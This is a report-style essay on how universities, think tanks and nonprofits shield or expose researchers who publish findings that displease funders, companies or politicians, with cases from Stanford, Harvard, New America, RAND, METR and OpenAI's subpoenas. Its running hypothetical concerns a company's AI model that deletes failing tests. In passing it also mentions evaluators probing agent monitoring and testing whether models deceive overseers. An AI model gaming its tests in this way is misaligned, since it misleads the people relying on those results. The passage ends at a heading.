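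Stanford denied that it was dismantling the Stanford Internet Observatory. In a statement, the observatory denied that outside pressure had shut it down, but conceded that its founding grants would soon run out. Jeff Hancock, a professor of communication and its former faculty sponsor, took over, and the work continued "in alignment with" his research agenda. His staff would still study the psychology of misinformation around the 2024 election, but would no longer do rapid tracking of election rumours.

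### Pressure and money

Outside pressure and lack of money can together explain why a centre closes. Michigan Public cites a Washington Post report that the Observatory had struggled to raise funds in an increasingly hostile climate. If political attacks scare off donors, a university can let a team go when the grants run out and truthfully say it had no money to keep them.

Stanford kept the research on child safety, an academic journal, a conference and a teaching programme, while the election partnership, which had drawn most of the attacks, ended. This is what one would expect if Stanford had given in to pressure, but the parts it kept might have survived anyway. The journal had its own grant from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic funder, and the other activities suited Professor Hancock's interests.

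By the same test, the dataset report is an unlikely cause, because it came from the Observatory's child safety work, which Stanford kept. Taken alone, the timing looks suspicious, since the Observatory lost much of its staff six months after the report embarrassed the makers of AI image generators.

DiResta thinks lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure together led Stanford to close the Observatory. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026), an opinion piece, agrees that the litigation effectively shut it down, but adds no new evidence from inside the university. DiResta lost a job over this and is hardly neutral, but she is also grateful to Stanford for fighting the case, which makes her account look less like a grudge. She complains that the university would not defend the research in public as it had in court.

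Stanford and its researchers did well in court. Missouri and Louisiana dropped the researchers from their suit against the Biden administration, and the Supreme Court threw out the rest of the case in June 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Conservative Radio Host Ends Suit Against Stanford, Meta, TikTok* (2026) reports that Wayne Allyn Root withdrew another suit in January 2026 but kept the right to refile it.

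The longest case was *Hines v. Stamos*. America First Legal, an organisation run by the former Trump adviser Stephen Miller, filed it in May 2023 for Jill Hines, a campaigner against COVID-19 restrictions, and Jim Hoft, the founder of a conservative website. The judge initially refused to dismiss the case and allowed the plaintiffs to demand documents, a ruling America First Legal announced under the headline *VICTORY — U.S. District Court Denies Stanford Internet Observatory, Atlantic Council, and Aspen*. The same judge dismissed the case on 1 July 2026, after finding no factual basis for the claim that the researchers had coerced platforms into censoring the plaintiffs.

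Hines appealed, and lost again on 24 November. Reason's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Lawsuit Over Facebook Removal* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Facebook had removed one of Hines's posts, about masks, on 9 September 2020. On 8 September, the Democratic National Committee had sent the Election Integrity Partnership a list of more than 200 pages and posts, including a different post by Hines. Hines argued that the timing showed the researchers had alerted Facebook. But the document search found no message between the partnership and Facebook about her, and the partnership had marked her posts in its records as outside its scope.

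The appeal judges held that timing alone could not connect the researchers to the removal, so Hines had no standing to bring the claim. They considered only the claims against Stanford and Stamos. They didn't decide whether researchers may lawfully report posts to platforms, so another plaintiff with better evidence could raise the question again.

The victory came more than two years after DiResta's contract had lapsed. DiResta (2026) argues in *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* that such suits are meant to drain the defendants, and that the people who file them face no penalty for losing. Whatever the plaintiffs intended, few research groups could pay for three and a half years of litigation themselves.

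AI evaluators may face similar accusations. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (September 2026), the Foundation for Freedom Online likened the growth of AI safety evaluation, including METR's work, to the early days of what it calls the "censorship industry". It points to people who have moved from studying disinformation to AI, and warns that evaluators could gain influence over what AI systems tell the public. It also objects that investors in AI companies fund the organisations that assess those companies, which is a fair concern whether or not the comparison holds.

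The Election Integrity Partnership is only loosely comparable to AI evaluators such as METR, because it reported people's posts to platforms, whereas they test what models can do. Evaluators could still face an expensive lawsuit based on the comparison.

### What to settle before joining a university

A group should find out who signs appointments and accepts grants, because support from the university's leaders may not bind the department. The Future of Humanity Institute had an approved grant and still needed hundreds of emails. It helps to have a written agreement that lets the director hire within a set budget and says what happens if the department imposes a freeze. Heads of department change every few years, and the next one may be less supportive.

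A centre should also compare the end dates of its grant and staff contracts with its expected publication date. Suppose the five researchers who found that Norvane's model deletes failing tests have a grant until December 2029 but contracts only until December 2028, and they plan to publish in the spring of 2029. By the time Norvane disputes the result, the university may no longer employ anyone who can answer, even if the grant is still running. Contracts that run for a year past publication would cost more, but they would remove the easiest way for a nervous host to get rid of the researchers, which is to let their contracts expire.

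The legal office is one of the best reasons to choose a university, since a small charity may have to pay for lawyers itself. The university's promise of a defence should cover individual researchers and students as well as the institution, and subpoenas as well as lawsuits. It should also cover people after they leave. *Hines v. Stamos* lasted longer than any of the Future of Humanity Institute's initial contracts, so a researcher could easily be out of a job before a similar case ended.

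Finally, a group needs to know whether it can leave its university. Allan Dafoe joined the Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program, which became the institute's largest team. In 2021 the program left Oxford and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg writes that it left to escape the faculty's restrictions and has been very successful since. The rest of the institute stayed, and Oxford closed it in 2024. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

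This is only limited evidence that leaving was wise, because the two groups were not equally placed. The governance team was large and growing, and worked on a subject that was about to attract much more attention. A smaller team might have lost the Oxford name and found nothing to replace it. The timing probably helped too, since the team left about a year into the freeze, when it still had people to take with it.

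Leaving is easier if the group has arranged the terms in advance. The university holds the grants, so both it and the funder usually have to agree before unspent money can move with the researchers. The university may also own the data and code. Some staff may have visas that depend on their employer, and doctoral students will normally stay enrolled where they are. If the group tests unreleased models, the university will often have signed the access agreement too. A new host would then need a new agreement, and a company that disliked the group's last paper could decline to sign it.

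## Company gifts and research contracts at universities

Universities seldom ask to approve their researchers' papers, but a company that pays for the research may. The company can give an unrestricted gift, with no contract for particular work or results, or sign a sponsored research agreement, a contract to pay for defined research. It can ask for much more under a contract, and a few words in the terms can determine whether an adverse finding becomes public.

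### What each route lets a company ask for

Stanford University's 1979 policy *Gift vs. Sponsored Projects and Distinctions from Other Forms of Funding*, last revised in 2022, defines a gift as something of value from a donor who expects nothing significant back except recognition. The donor can limit the money to a purpose, such as research on AI reliability, and can ask for progress reports, but gets no rights to data or inventions. Columbia University's *Can my agreement be a gift?* adds that a donor can't review appointments or direct research towards a particular result or point of view.

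Under a sponsored research agreement, the researchers commit to a plan of work, usually with a schedule and an itemised budget. The company can require technical reports and rights in the data, and often gets back any unspent money. CSU Pueblo's *Guidance on Distinguishing Gift vs Grants in External Funding* warns that sponsors often reserve the right to recover money if the university doesn't deliver the promised work. A gift, by contrast, is irrevocable under Southern Utah University's policy.

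Universities charge overheads on contracts and usually a smaller fee on gifts, so both the company and the researcher can be tempted to call a contract a gift. University of California policy forbids employees to help mislabel contracts in this way. A "gift" that comes with a promised report is really a contract, but it may lack the clause that protects the right to publish. The University of California Academic Senate's *Restrictions on Research Funding Sources* (2004) came with a report on problematic clauses in gifts as well as in contracts and grants.

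A company that makes a genuine gift has no right to see a paper before publication. It can still choose whom to support, and researchers may hope for another gift. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on prompts that discourage users from sharing undesirable posts, a topic that draws attention away from the platforms' own design. A gift can also affect researchers who receive none of it if a dean worries about offending the donor, though such worries are seldom documented.

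### The clauses that decide publication

Large American universities generally refuse to give a sponsor a veto over publication, but they let it read a paper first to look for its confidential information and for inventions to patent. Stanford publishes its time limits for this review in *Openness in Research*, which dates from 1969, Harvard in its *Policy on Publications* (2011), and Arizona State in *RSP 406*, revised in March 2025. *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 66* (Mears, 1996) summarises the University of California's rules. The University of Texas System has a *Publication Clause Checklist for Sponsored Research Agreements and Clinical Trial Agreements* for its contract negotiators. MassTech, a public agency in Massachusetts, has a model agreement (2022).

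| Policy or model | Sponsor's review | Longest usual delay, including patent filing |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | Up to 90 days | 90 days |
| Harvard University | 30 days | 60 days |
| Arizona State University | 30 days | 90 days |
| University of California, in Mears | 60 to 90 days | 90 days |
| UT System | 10 to 60 days | 150 days |
| MassTech | 30 days | 60 or 90 days |

Stanford, Harvard and Arizona State all allow exceptions, so a group should check its own contract as well as the policy.

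A 90-day delay matters less for a drug that will be on sale for twenty years than for an AI model, which a company could launch while a paper about its faults is still under review. A clause that shortens the review for urgent safety findings would help. Harvard already asks for something similar in multi-site studies, where its researchers should be free to publish early to warn the public of a serious danger.

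Universities also have self-interested reasons to protect publication. Arizona State warns that if it accepts restrictions, it could lose the exemption from export controls that American law gives to open research, and Harvard mentions that restrictions could lead to a tax bill. University lawyers may therefore defend the right to publish even if nobody at the university cares about the paper.

The definition of confidential information can matter more than the number of days. UT System warns about clauses that cover whatever the researchers develop as well as what the company gives them, which makes the results themselves confidential. The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* requires sponsors to label proprietary material before they hand it over, and Stanford requires them to identify the sentences they say disclose it.

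**Ownership.** A sponsor that owns the data may argue that it also controls publication, so UT System advises mentioning the right to publish wherever a contract covers ownership. *Intellectual Property and Sponsored Research*, from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), gives sponsors rights to agreed deliverables but not to student theses or journal papers.

Research contracts commonly let either party end the work early with a month or two of notice, so a company that dislikes the first results can stop paying. A publication policy won't prevent this. The contract should at least say that the right to publish continues after termination and that the company will cover salaries the university has already promised.

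**Company data and models.** Stanford refuses projects that depend on confidential data so central that a group member without access to it couldn't participate fully. It also refuses projects if any document establishing the funding must stay secret. Tests of an unreleased model could easily conflict with these rules, especially since labs' access contracts with outside assessors are rarely public. The policy lets companies protect confidential information they supply, so much would depend on how Stanford's officials interpret it. A strict openness rule protects findings, but it may also keep a university out of the research.

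**Computing credits.** Researchers who receive donated credits for a company's cloud service or AI models normally still have to accept the product's terms of use. Some software licences forbid customers from publishing test results without permission. The award letter should override any such term, and the credits should last long enough to repeat an experiment that the company disputes.

Suppose Norvane pays the university for the five researchers' tests of its coding agent. An acceptable publication clause might read:

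> The University may publish the results of the Research. It will send Norvane each manuscript 30 days before submission. Norvane may comment, and may ask the University to remove information that Norvane supplied in writing and marked as confidential. Any such request must identify each sentence concerned. The results are not confidential information, whoever owns the data. This clause continues to apply after either party ends the Agreement.

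A dangerous one might read:

> The University may publish the results of the Research with Norvane's prior written consent, which Norvane will not unreasonably withhold. Confidential information means all information that Norvane supplies or that the University produces in the course of the Research.

The consent clause is dangerous even though Norvane promises to be reasonable. If Norvane refused, the university might have to go to court to prove the refusal unreasonable, and the model could be on sale long before a judge decided. The definition of confidential information also covers the finding that the agent deletes failing tests. UT System's remedy for a consent clause is to replace "consent" with "review".

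A university policy that protects publication doesn't help if someone signs a contract that ignores it. The University of California had a longstanding policy that normally denied sponsors the final decision on publication, but Betty Dong, a researcher at its San Francisco campus, signed an agreement that let a drug company block publication. The company used it to stop a paper that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* was going to publish and that would probably have hurt the company's business. The university's lawyers advised Dong that contesting the contract could harm both her and the university. In 1996 California's legislature passed an advisory resolution urging public universities to refuse such clauses. The journal published the study in 1997.

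### Joan Donovan's complaint against Harvard

Joan Donovan's dispute with Harvard was about donors and involved no publication clause. Donovan joined the Harvard Kennedy School, a school of public policy, in December 2018 and ran a project on online misinformation. The nonprofit legal group Whistleblower Aid sent Harvard and the US Secretary of Education a complaint, *Disclosure of Evidence of Meta (formerly Facebook) influencing Harvard University's Kennedy School* (2023), accusing the school of ending the project to protect donors with ties to Meta.

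In October 2021 Donovan was planning a public archive of internal Facebook documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had disclosed. Late that month she discussed them with the Dean's Council, a fundraising body whose members included Elliot Schrage, Facebook's former head of communications. On 7 December the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Meta's founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, committed $500 million to Harvard for an AI centre. Donovan says that in August 2022 the school's dean, Douglas Elmendorf, froze the project's hiring and fundraising and told her she did not have academic freedom. The project ended on 31 August 2023, although the complaint says her contract ran until the end of 2024.

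Harvard Kennedy School's *Statement by HKS on recent news concerning allegations against the Kennedy School* calls the claims of donor interference false. The school says that faculty members must lead all its research projects, that this project's original faculty leader had left, and that it could not find another. *Misinformation Expert Joan Donovan Calls for Investigation Into HKS* (Montgomery, 2023) reports Donovan's reply that Harvard routinely makes exceptions to this rule and had made one for her.

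The $500 million gift is the weakest part of the complaint. It was for a university-wide centre, and the Kennedy School says in The Star's *Whistleblower allegation* (2023) that it received none of the money. The complaint also points to the dean's friendship with Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's former chief operating officer. Elmendorf had been her adviser at Harvard and, as the Columbia Journalism Review notes, attended her wedding four days before he moved to close the project. The friendship is a possible motive, but it doesn't show that Sandberg asked for anything or that he acted for her benefit. Semafor's *Inside Harvard's misinformation meltdown* (2023) suggests a different motive, the school's discomfort with Donovan's "high-profile and politically charged work".

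A recording contradicts Donovan's account of the Dean's Council meeting. According to the complaint, Schrage monopolised the discussion and attacked her reading of the leaked documents. The *Chronicle of Higher Education* obtained a video from the school, and HotAir's *Leading Misinformation Expert Accused of Misinformation* (2024), a post on a conservative blog, reproduces the newspaper's description of it. Schrage said he disagreed with much of the analysis, but didn't mention the documents. He spoke for three minutes, and Donovan then answered for five and a half without interruption. Her lawyer suggested that someone might have edited the video, but there is no evidence of this. Eleven former members of her project told the *Chronicle* that they had seen no evidence of pressure from Meta. This evidence makes Donovan a less reliable witness, but it doesn't show what donors said to the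 dean in private.

Harvard also went ahead with the archive. Latanya Sweeney, the professor in charge, let Meta suggest redactions a few weeks before the launch, and her team decided which to accept. Donovan considers the published archive less open than the one she had planned. But Harvard would have had good reason not to publish the documents at all if it had wanted to protect Meta.

No court or government agency is known to have ruled on the complaint. The available evidence favours Harvard on the $500 million gift, but it doesn't establish why the project closed. Donovan says she had raised $12 million for it and knew of no search for a professor to lead it. The school's internal records could show how hard it looked for one, and whether it enforced the rule as strictly for other projects.

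Harvard's account, even if entirely correct, should worry researchers in staff posts. Elmendorf told Montgomery that faculty members have the final say over which projects to pursue, what money to seek and when results are ready to publish. The professor who sponsors a staff researcher's project could therefore hold back the findings.

### Stanford's transparency index

Stanford researchers regularly publish a ranking that embarrasses AI companies, even though the university takes money from the industry. Abdalla and Abdalla found that technology company funding was common among AI professors at four universities, including Stanford. The ranking comes mainly from the Center for Research on Foundation Models, part of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which has a programme for corporate affiliates.

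Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, such as the sources of their training data. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was 41, down from 58 the year before. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Google scored zero for basic information about its models.

The average fell partly because the researchers changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. But companies also cooperated less. Of those the researchers contacted, 30 percent agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent in 2024. Anthropic and Mistral prepared reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers gathered the information themselves.

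Stanford publicised the result on its news site in *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), which gave the average as 40. HAI also criticised xAI and Midjourney by name in its own article on the index.

HAI is part of Stanford, so the university's openness policy applies to it, and a company that sponsors its research normally can't veto publication. The policy doesn't cap how much the institute may accept from companies it ranks, or prevent a donor from withdrawing support after a bad score.

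The researchers themselves also have ties to companies. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) disclose in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that Kevin Klyman began a role at Google in October 2025. They state that the scores were final before then, that he had no further part in the project, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. The disclosure would be more useful if it included when the job discussions began, since a researcher who hopes to join a company may already have a reason to please it.

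The index is good evidence that a university with industry money can publish criticism of the industry. But it is easier to produce and publish than much AI safety research. It relies on public information and voluntary company reports, so a company can't stop it by withdrawing access. A poor transparency score also does a company less damage than evidence that its model is dangerous. Stanford had cut much of its Internet Observatory the year before, under political pressure and with the observatory's grants running out, so the university may not protect every unpopular research group equally.

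### Disputes in 2026

The Daily Bruin's *UCLA's AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026), a student newspaper column from 12 November, urges researchers who work with AI companies to consider the harm their work could do. In 2026 UCLA's engineering school launched a $125 million semiconductor hub with Meta, Broadcom and three other companies. Some UCLA computer science labs work with Amazon and Coco Robotics. The columnist worries that competition between AI companies leads them to disregard serious risks, but doesn't allege that any company suppressed a finding at UCLA.

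UCLA belongs to the University of California, so sponsors of the hub's research shouldn't normally have the final say over publication. But the policy that Mears summarises allows exceptions, including for work that is clearly a product the sponsor is buying. One would have to read the hub's agreement and see which of its projects count as research to judge whether the hub's researchers could publish a result that hurt Meta.

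There is stronger evidence of what Meta has wanted from academics. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes internal documents, made public in October 2026, which show that Meta set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media use to worsening mental health. Law360 doesn't connect the plan to any university funding, and setting a goal doesn't prove that anyone achieved it. But a company's own statement of its aims is much better evidence than the timing of a gift, and Donovan had no comparable statement from Meta about her project.

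## Think tanks and independent nonprofits

Joan Donovan could at least argue that Harvard owed her academic freedom, but staff at a think tank or an independent nonprofit usually have no such claim. Their managers can set the organisation's positions, refuse to publish a report and dismiss its author. Staff don't have tenure, and American law lets most employers dismiss people for almost any reason, with exceptions such as discrimination.

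Managers use this power to varying degrees. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, expects its staff to take the same position in public, while the Brookings Institution takes no institutional positions and lets its scholars disagree publicly. At a think tank like Heritage, an analyst with an unwelcome finding may have to persuade the employer before any funder hears about it.

A nonprofit's board of directors appoints the president, approves the budget and can rewrite the rules on publication. Only a court or the state officials who supervise charities can overrule the board, and they deal with misused money rather than unpublished papers. A professor in a dispute with a dean, by contrast, can often go to a faculty committee. But a small nonprofit can adopt a strong rule protecting publication at a single board meeting, while a university centre must follow its university's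 policy.

### New America and Google

In 2017 Barry Lynn ran the Open Markets programme at New America, a think tank in Washington. His team of about ten argued that a few large companies, including Google, had too much power over the economy. Google, Eric Schmidt and Schmidt's family foundation had given New America more than $21 million, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Santa Clara University's *A Debate About Google and Its Critics*. Schmidt was executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and had chaired New America's board until 2016.

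In June 2016 Open Markets held a conference on monopolies with Senator Elizabeth Warren as the main speaker. Beforehand, New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, and its chief fundraiser emailed Lynn to say Google was worried the event would leave out its views. Slaughter said New America was trying to expand its relationship with the company, and urged Lynn to "just THINK about how you are imperiling funding for others". The blog Progress Pond reproduces this part of the newspaper's report.

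A year later the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Lynn published a statement praising the fine. In it he also called on American regulators to build on the precedent against Google and other dominant platforms such as Amazon, as Naked Capitalism's *New America Foundation Head Anne-Marie Slaughter Botches Laundering Google's Money* (2017) records. Schmidt let Slaughter know he was unhappy with the statement. Within 72 hours Slaughter told Lynn that the whole team had to leave, according to a team member's account in The Intercept's *How I Got Fired From a D.C. Think Tank* (2017).

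Slaughter wrote in the email that the decision was "in no way based on the content" of Lynn's work, but also accused Lynn of "imperiling the institution as a whole", Fortune (2017) reported. When the story became public that August, Slaughter (2017), in *New America's Response to the New York Times*, called the suggestion that Google had lobbied for the team's removal "absolutely false". Open Markets had been at New America for more than ten years, so Google already knew its views. New America complained that Lynn had repeatedly refused to be open and collegial with the rest of the organisation. Its executive vice-president called the separation a mutual decision, which is hard to believe, because in emails that The Intercept (2017) obtained, Lynn blamed the dismissal on pressure from Google.

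Slaughter's point about the ten years is fair, since Google had kept giving money while the team criticised it. Lynn may also have been a difficult colleague. But in emails from 2016, a year before the dismissal, New America's president linked Lynn's work to the money Google might give. The emails don't show that Google asked for anyone's removal, and it may not have needed to, because a president hoping for a larger donation can work out what would please the donor. This is much better evidence of a funder's influence than Donovan had against Harvard.

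The statement disappeared from New America's website for a few hours and then came back, so readers could still see it, although the people who wrote it suffered for it. Lynn and most of the team set up the Open Markets Institute, a separate nonprofit that takes no money from corporations. The dismissal brought their ideas a great deal of attention, as The Hill noted in a profile of Lynn later that year. In 2021 Lina Khan, who had worked for the programme at New America and then for the institute, became chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two main American competition regulators.

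New America therefore failed to silence the team, if that was the aim. But Lynn was well known, a newspaper had covered the story, and his subject was becoming popular in both parties. A group that lost its host institution over a technical report on AI safeguards might find it much harder to raise money for a new organization.

### RAND and Open Philanthropy

At New America, the worry was that a funder had punished a critic. Critics of RAND, a large nonprofit research organisation that works mainly for the American government, worried instead that a funder had used a respected think tank to get the policy it wanted.

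In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety information to the government. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) cites a Politico report that RAND was heavily involved in drafting the order. RAND was also receiving large sums from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had been the Future of Humanity Institute's biggest donor and whose AI grants focus on the risks of advanced systems.

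Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, partly for a fund to inform policymakers about emerging technology. It gave another $10.5 million in the month of the order, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). Later gifts included $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) records another $2.5 million in May 2025. These four gifts total $24.5 million.

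RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results. Members of Congress were not satisfied. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Republican senator Ted Cruz pointed out that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had acknowledged helping the White House with the order, while a spokesperson later described RAND's part as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz thought the order would discourage innovation and protect established AI companies. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) describes his requests to RAND, which included a detailed account of its role and a list of its federal grants and contracts for work on AI or misinformation.

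Lawmakers had already questioned a possible partnership between RAND and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was responsible for the government's new AI Safety Institute. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* quotes their request that NIST hold AI safety research to the same scientific standards as other federally funded work. NIST replied that it was considering a competitive process and had not made a decision. The lawmakers' request was sensible regardless of who funded RAND, because a competition with published criteria makes it easier to see why the winner was chosen.

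None of this shows that Open Philanthropy asked for any provision in the order, or that RAND held back a finding the foundation disliked. Before the gifts, Matheny had worked on technology and security in the White House and at a government research agency, and Open Philanthropy gave this record as a reason for supporting RAND. RAND might have offered much the same advice without the money, though probably with fewer people to prepare it. The foundation's influence most likely came from choosing to support a president who already shared its concerns. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe companies choosing which scientists to support in the same way.

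RAND's main safeguards are review and disclosure. Experts from outside a project read its report before publication. The report names its funders and normally includes a notice that it doesn't necessarily reflect their opinions. These rules help RAND resist a funder who wants to change a conclusion, but they have little effect on which questions RAND studies.

Open Philanthropy let Matheny, RAND's president, decide how to spend each of these gifts. This keeps the donor out of individual studies but gives him more power inside RAND. A researcher there who wanted to show that the dangers of AI are exaggerated would be asking Matheny for money, and the foundation had picked him because he took those dangers seriously. There is no evidence that he turned such a researcher away. Still, a think tank's independence can depend on who distributes its gifts as well as on who gives them.

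### How METR became a separate charity

METR, the nonprofit that found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, started in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC is a nonprofit that does theoretical research on making AI systems safe. The team became a separate charity in December 2023, after what METR called an incubation period.

Since separating from ARC, METR has had a board that has to consider only METR. Inside ARC, directors also had to consider the theorists, who might have suffered if a test result had offended a frontier lab. A lawsuit over an evaluation could also have used up money meant for theory. Separation let each organisation take risks with only its own reputation and money.

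METR also has its own mission, to "discover and publish evidence" about the abilities and risks of advanced AI. A board that buried a result to please a company would therefore be acting against the charity's stated purpose. Staff could object internally on those grounds, though they could rarely enforce the mission in court. METR can set its own donor rules too. It used to accept some gifts from employees of frontier labs, but has since tightened its rules to exclude them.

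An independent board can still include people from the same field as the organisation it oversees. METR's 2024 tax filing, as summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists Adam Gleave as an unpaid director. Gleave runs FAR.AI, another AI safety nonprofit. Such a director will understand the work much better than an outsider would, but people in a small field often share friends and funders. One or two directors from elsewhere would make a board more likely to question a decision that seems natural to everyone in the field.

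Legal independence also doesn't give an evaluator the right to publish what it learns from a company. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that early tests of GPT-4 and Claude took place under non-disclosure agreements, and that the team had no right to share its findings outside the labs. A new board could refuse another such agreement, but METR would still need a company willing to offer better terms.

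### Money without a parent

A university or a large parent charity can pay a team's salaries for a few months while the team looks for its next grant, but a new charity has only its own savings. METR took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, leaving $5.4 million at the end of the year. Its filing shows no savings from before that year. If all donations had then stopped, METR could have kept spending at the same rate for about eight months.

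The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, raised far less money than METR in 2024 but could still risk annoying a donor. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists revenue of $1.5 million that year and spending of $6.5 million. MIRI also had $16.5 million in assets and owed $1.25 million, so it could have kept spending at that rate for more than two years with no income, provided that it could turn the assets into cash.

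METR has since become much richer, with about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. But if a donor pays a commitment in yearly instalments and can cancel the later ones, the charity still has a reason to worry about what the donor thinks of its next report.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI was restructuring its for-profit business, and Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owns a rival, was suing to stop it. Each side in an American lawsuit can use subpoenas to legally demand documents or testimony from people outside the case. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, counted at least seven nonprofits that had disclosed receiving a subpoena from OpenAI. All had criticised the restructuring or appeared to oppose it.

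One was the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies and has a single employee, its founder Tyler Johnston. It had helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's history, and had organised an open letter about the restructuring with more than 10,000 signatures. In August 2025 a process server went to Johnston's home in Oklahoma with two subpoenas, one for him and one for the organisation. OpenAI asked for the source, amount and date of all the group's funding, and for all the group's documents about OpenAI's governance.

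The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. At $500 an hour, 75 hours of a lawyer's time would have cost more than half of that. The demand also threatened to expose the group's sources, because the report drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Former employees are among the few people outside a lab who know how it handles safety, and they have less reason to talk to a researcher who can't afford to keep their names confidential.

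Encode, a three-person policy group, received a similar demand, which a sheriff's deputy delivered to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, who is very critical of OpenAI, reproduces all nine requests. Several concern Musk, but one asks for all documents and communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported and the legislature was still debating. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thinks saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

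OpenAI said it issued the subpoenas because competitors might be paying its critics. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary spoke of exposing conflicts of interest. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case without fully disclosing its own funding. Kwon called subpoenas a routine part of litigation and said lawyers normally start by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate. He also said that deputies commonly deliver legal papers as a part-time job, and that OpenAI had been told someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time for the deputy's visit. Field reports that the visit surprised Calvin.

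Some of OpenAI's requests were reasonable, since a group that joins a lawsuit can expect questions about who funds it. A newsletter reposted by MEXC notes that Encode had received money from the Future of Life Institute, which Musk advises. Encode and the Midas Project both say that Musk has never funded them, and nobody has produced evidence that he did. The Midas Project also says that it had no part in Musk's case. OpenAI could have tested its theory by asking only about Musk's money, without requesting every document about a bill or a list of everyone who had ever donated.

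James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that such demands may suit a fight between two huge companies but are "really oppressive" when they target nonprofits. Kwon's defence has the same weakness, because a nonprofit may have to pay a lawyer just to learn that a demand is negotiable. Johnston learned only from a lawyer that the group didn't have to hand over everything. At OpenAI, Joshua Achiam, who led work on the company's mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

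OpenAI seems to have gained little from the subpoenas. In August 2025 a judge said the court was reconsidering its permission for some of OpenAI's searches after seeing how broad they were. Encode objected to handing over its private communications and, according to Calvin, never got an answer. Kwon later said the time for collecting evidence had ended with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. California's governor signed SB 53, and *The OpenAI Files* stayed public. A jury has since thrown out Musk's lawsuit (PBS, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*), but the verdict didn't decide whether the subpoenas were proper.

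The most lasting harm to the Midas Project may have been that it could not get legal insurance afterwards. Every insurer Johnston approached refused, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. A company can therefore make a small critic's next report riskier without winning in court. Stanford could afford the millions it spent defending its Internet Observatory, but the Midas Project could not have paid for a legal fight and stayed open.

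### Boards, publication rules and reserves

Suppose the five researchers who caught Norvane's model deleting failing tests set up their own charity. They should start with the bylaws, which determine who appoints and removes directors. In many charities the existing directors choose new ones, but a parent organisation or founding donor may keep the right to fill some seats. The other directors could outvote a Norvane investor who held one of five seats, but an investor with the right to appoint three of the five would control the charity and could have any promise of editorial freedom on its website withdrawn.

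The publication rule should name the person who makes the final decision and list the acceptable reasons for delay, such as a factual error, a legal problem or details that would help an attacker. Anyone who holds up a paper should have to give the authors a written reason and a deadline for settling the matter. Changing the rule should require more than a simple majority of the board, so that a bare majority can't abolish it during a dispute. Employers usually own what their staff write, so it helps if authors have written permission to publish elsewhere when the charity declines.

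None of this would have saved Lynn's job, because New America did publish the statement. Researchers who expect to upset a funder could ask for contracts that promise, say, six months' pay if the charity dismisses them without cause within a year of publication. A determined president could still dismiss them, but the pay would give the team time to find another host.

The charity's usable reserves can be smaller than its bank balance. If it spends $1.5 million a year and has $750,000 in the bank, but donors gave $500,000 of that for a different project, only $250,000 is available for salaries and lawyers. That covers two months of spending, rather than the six the full balance would cover.

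Directors' and officers' insurance usually covers claims against a charity's leaders, but it may not pay for answering a subpoena in somebody else's lawsuit, which Encode and the Midas Project had to do. Many policies also cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so a charity that lets one lapse may have no cover for a report it published years earlier. The researchers should buy insurance before they publish anything about Norvane, because insurers may refuse to sell it to them afterwards.

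## Fiscal sponsors

Setting up a charity takes months. If the five researchers want to start testing Norvane's model sooner, they can become a sponsored project of an existing charity and use its legal status. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and built the FrontierMath benchmark, started this way, and so did Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their overseers.

### How sponsorship works

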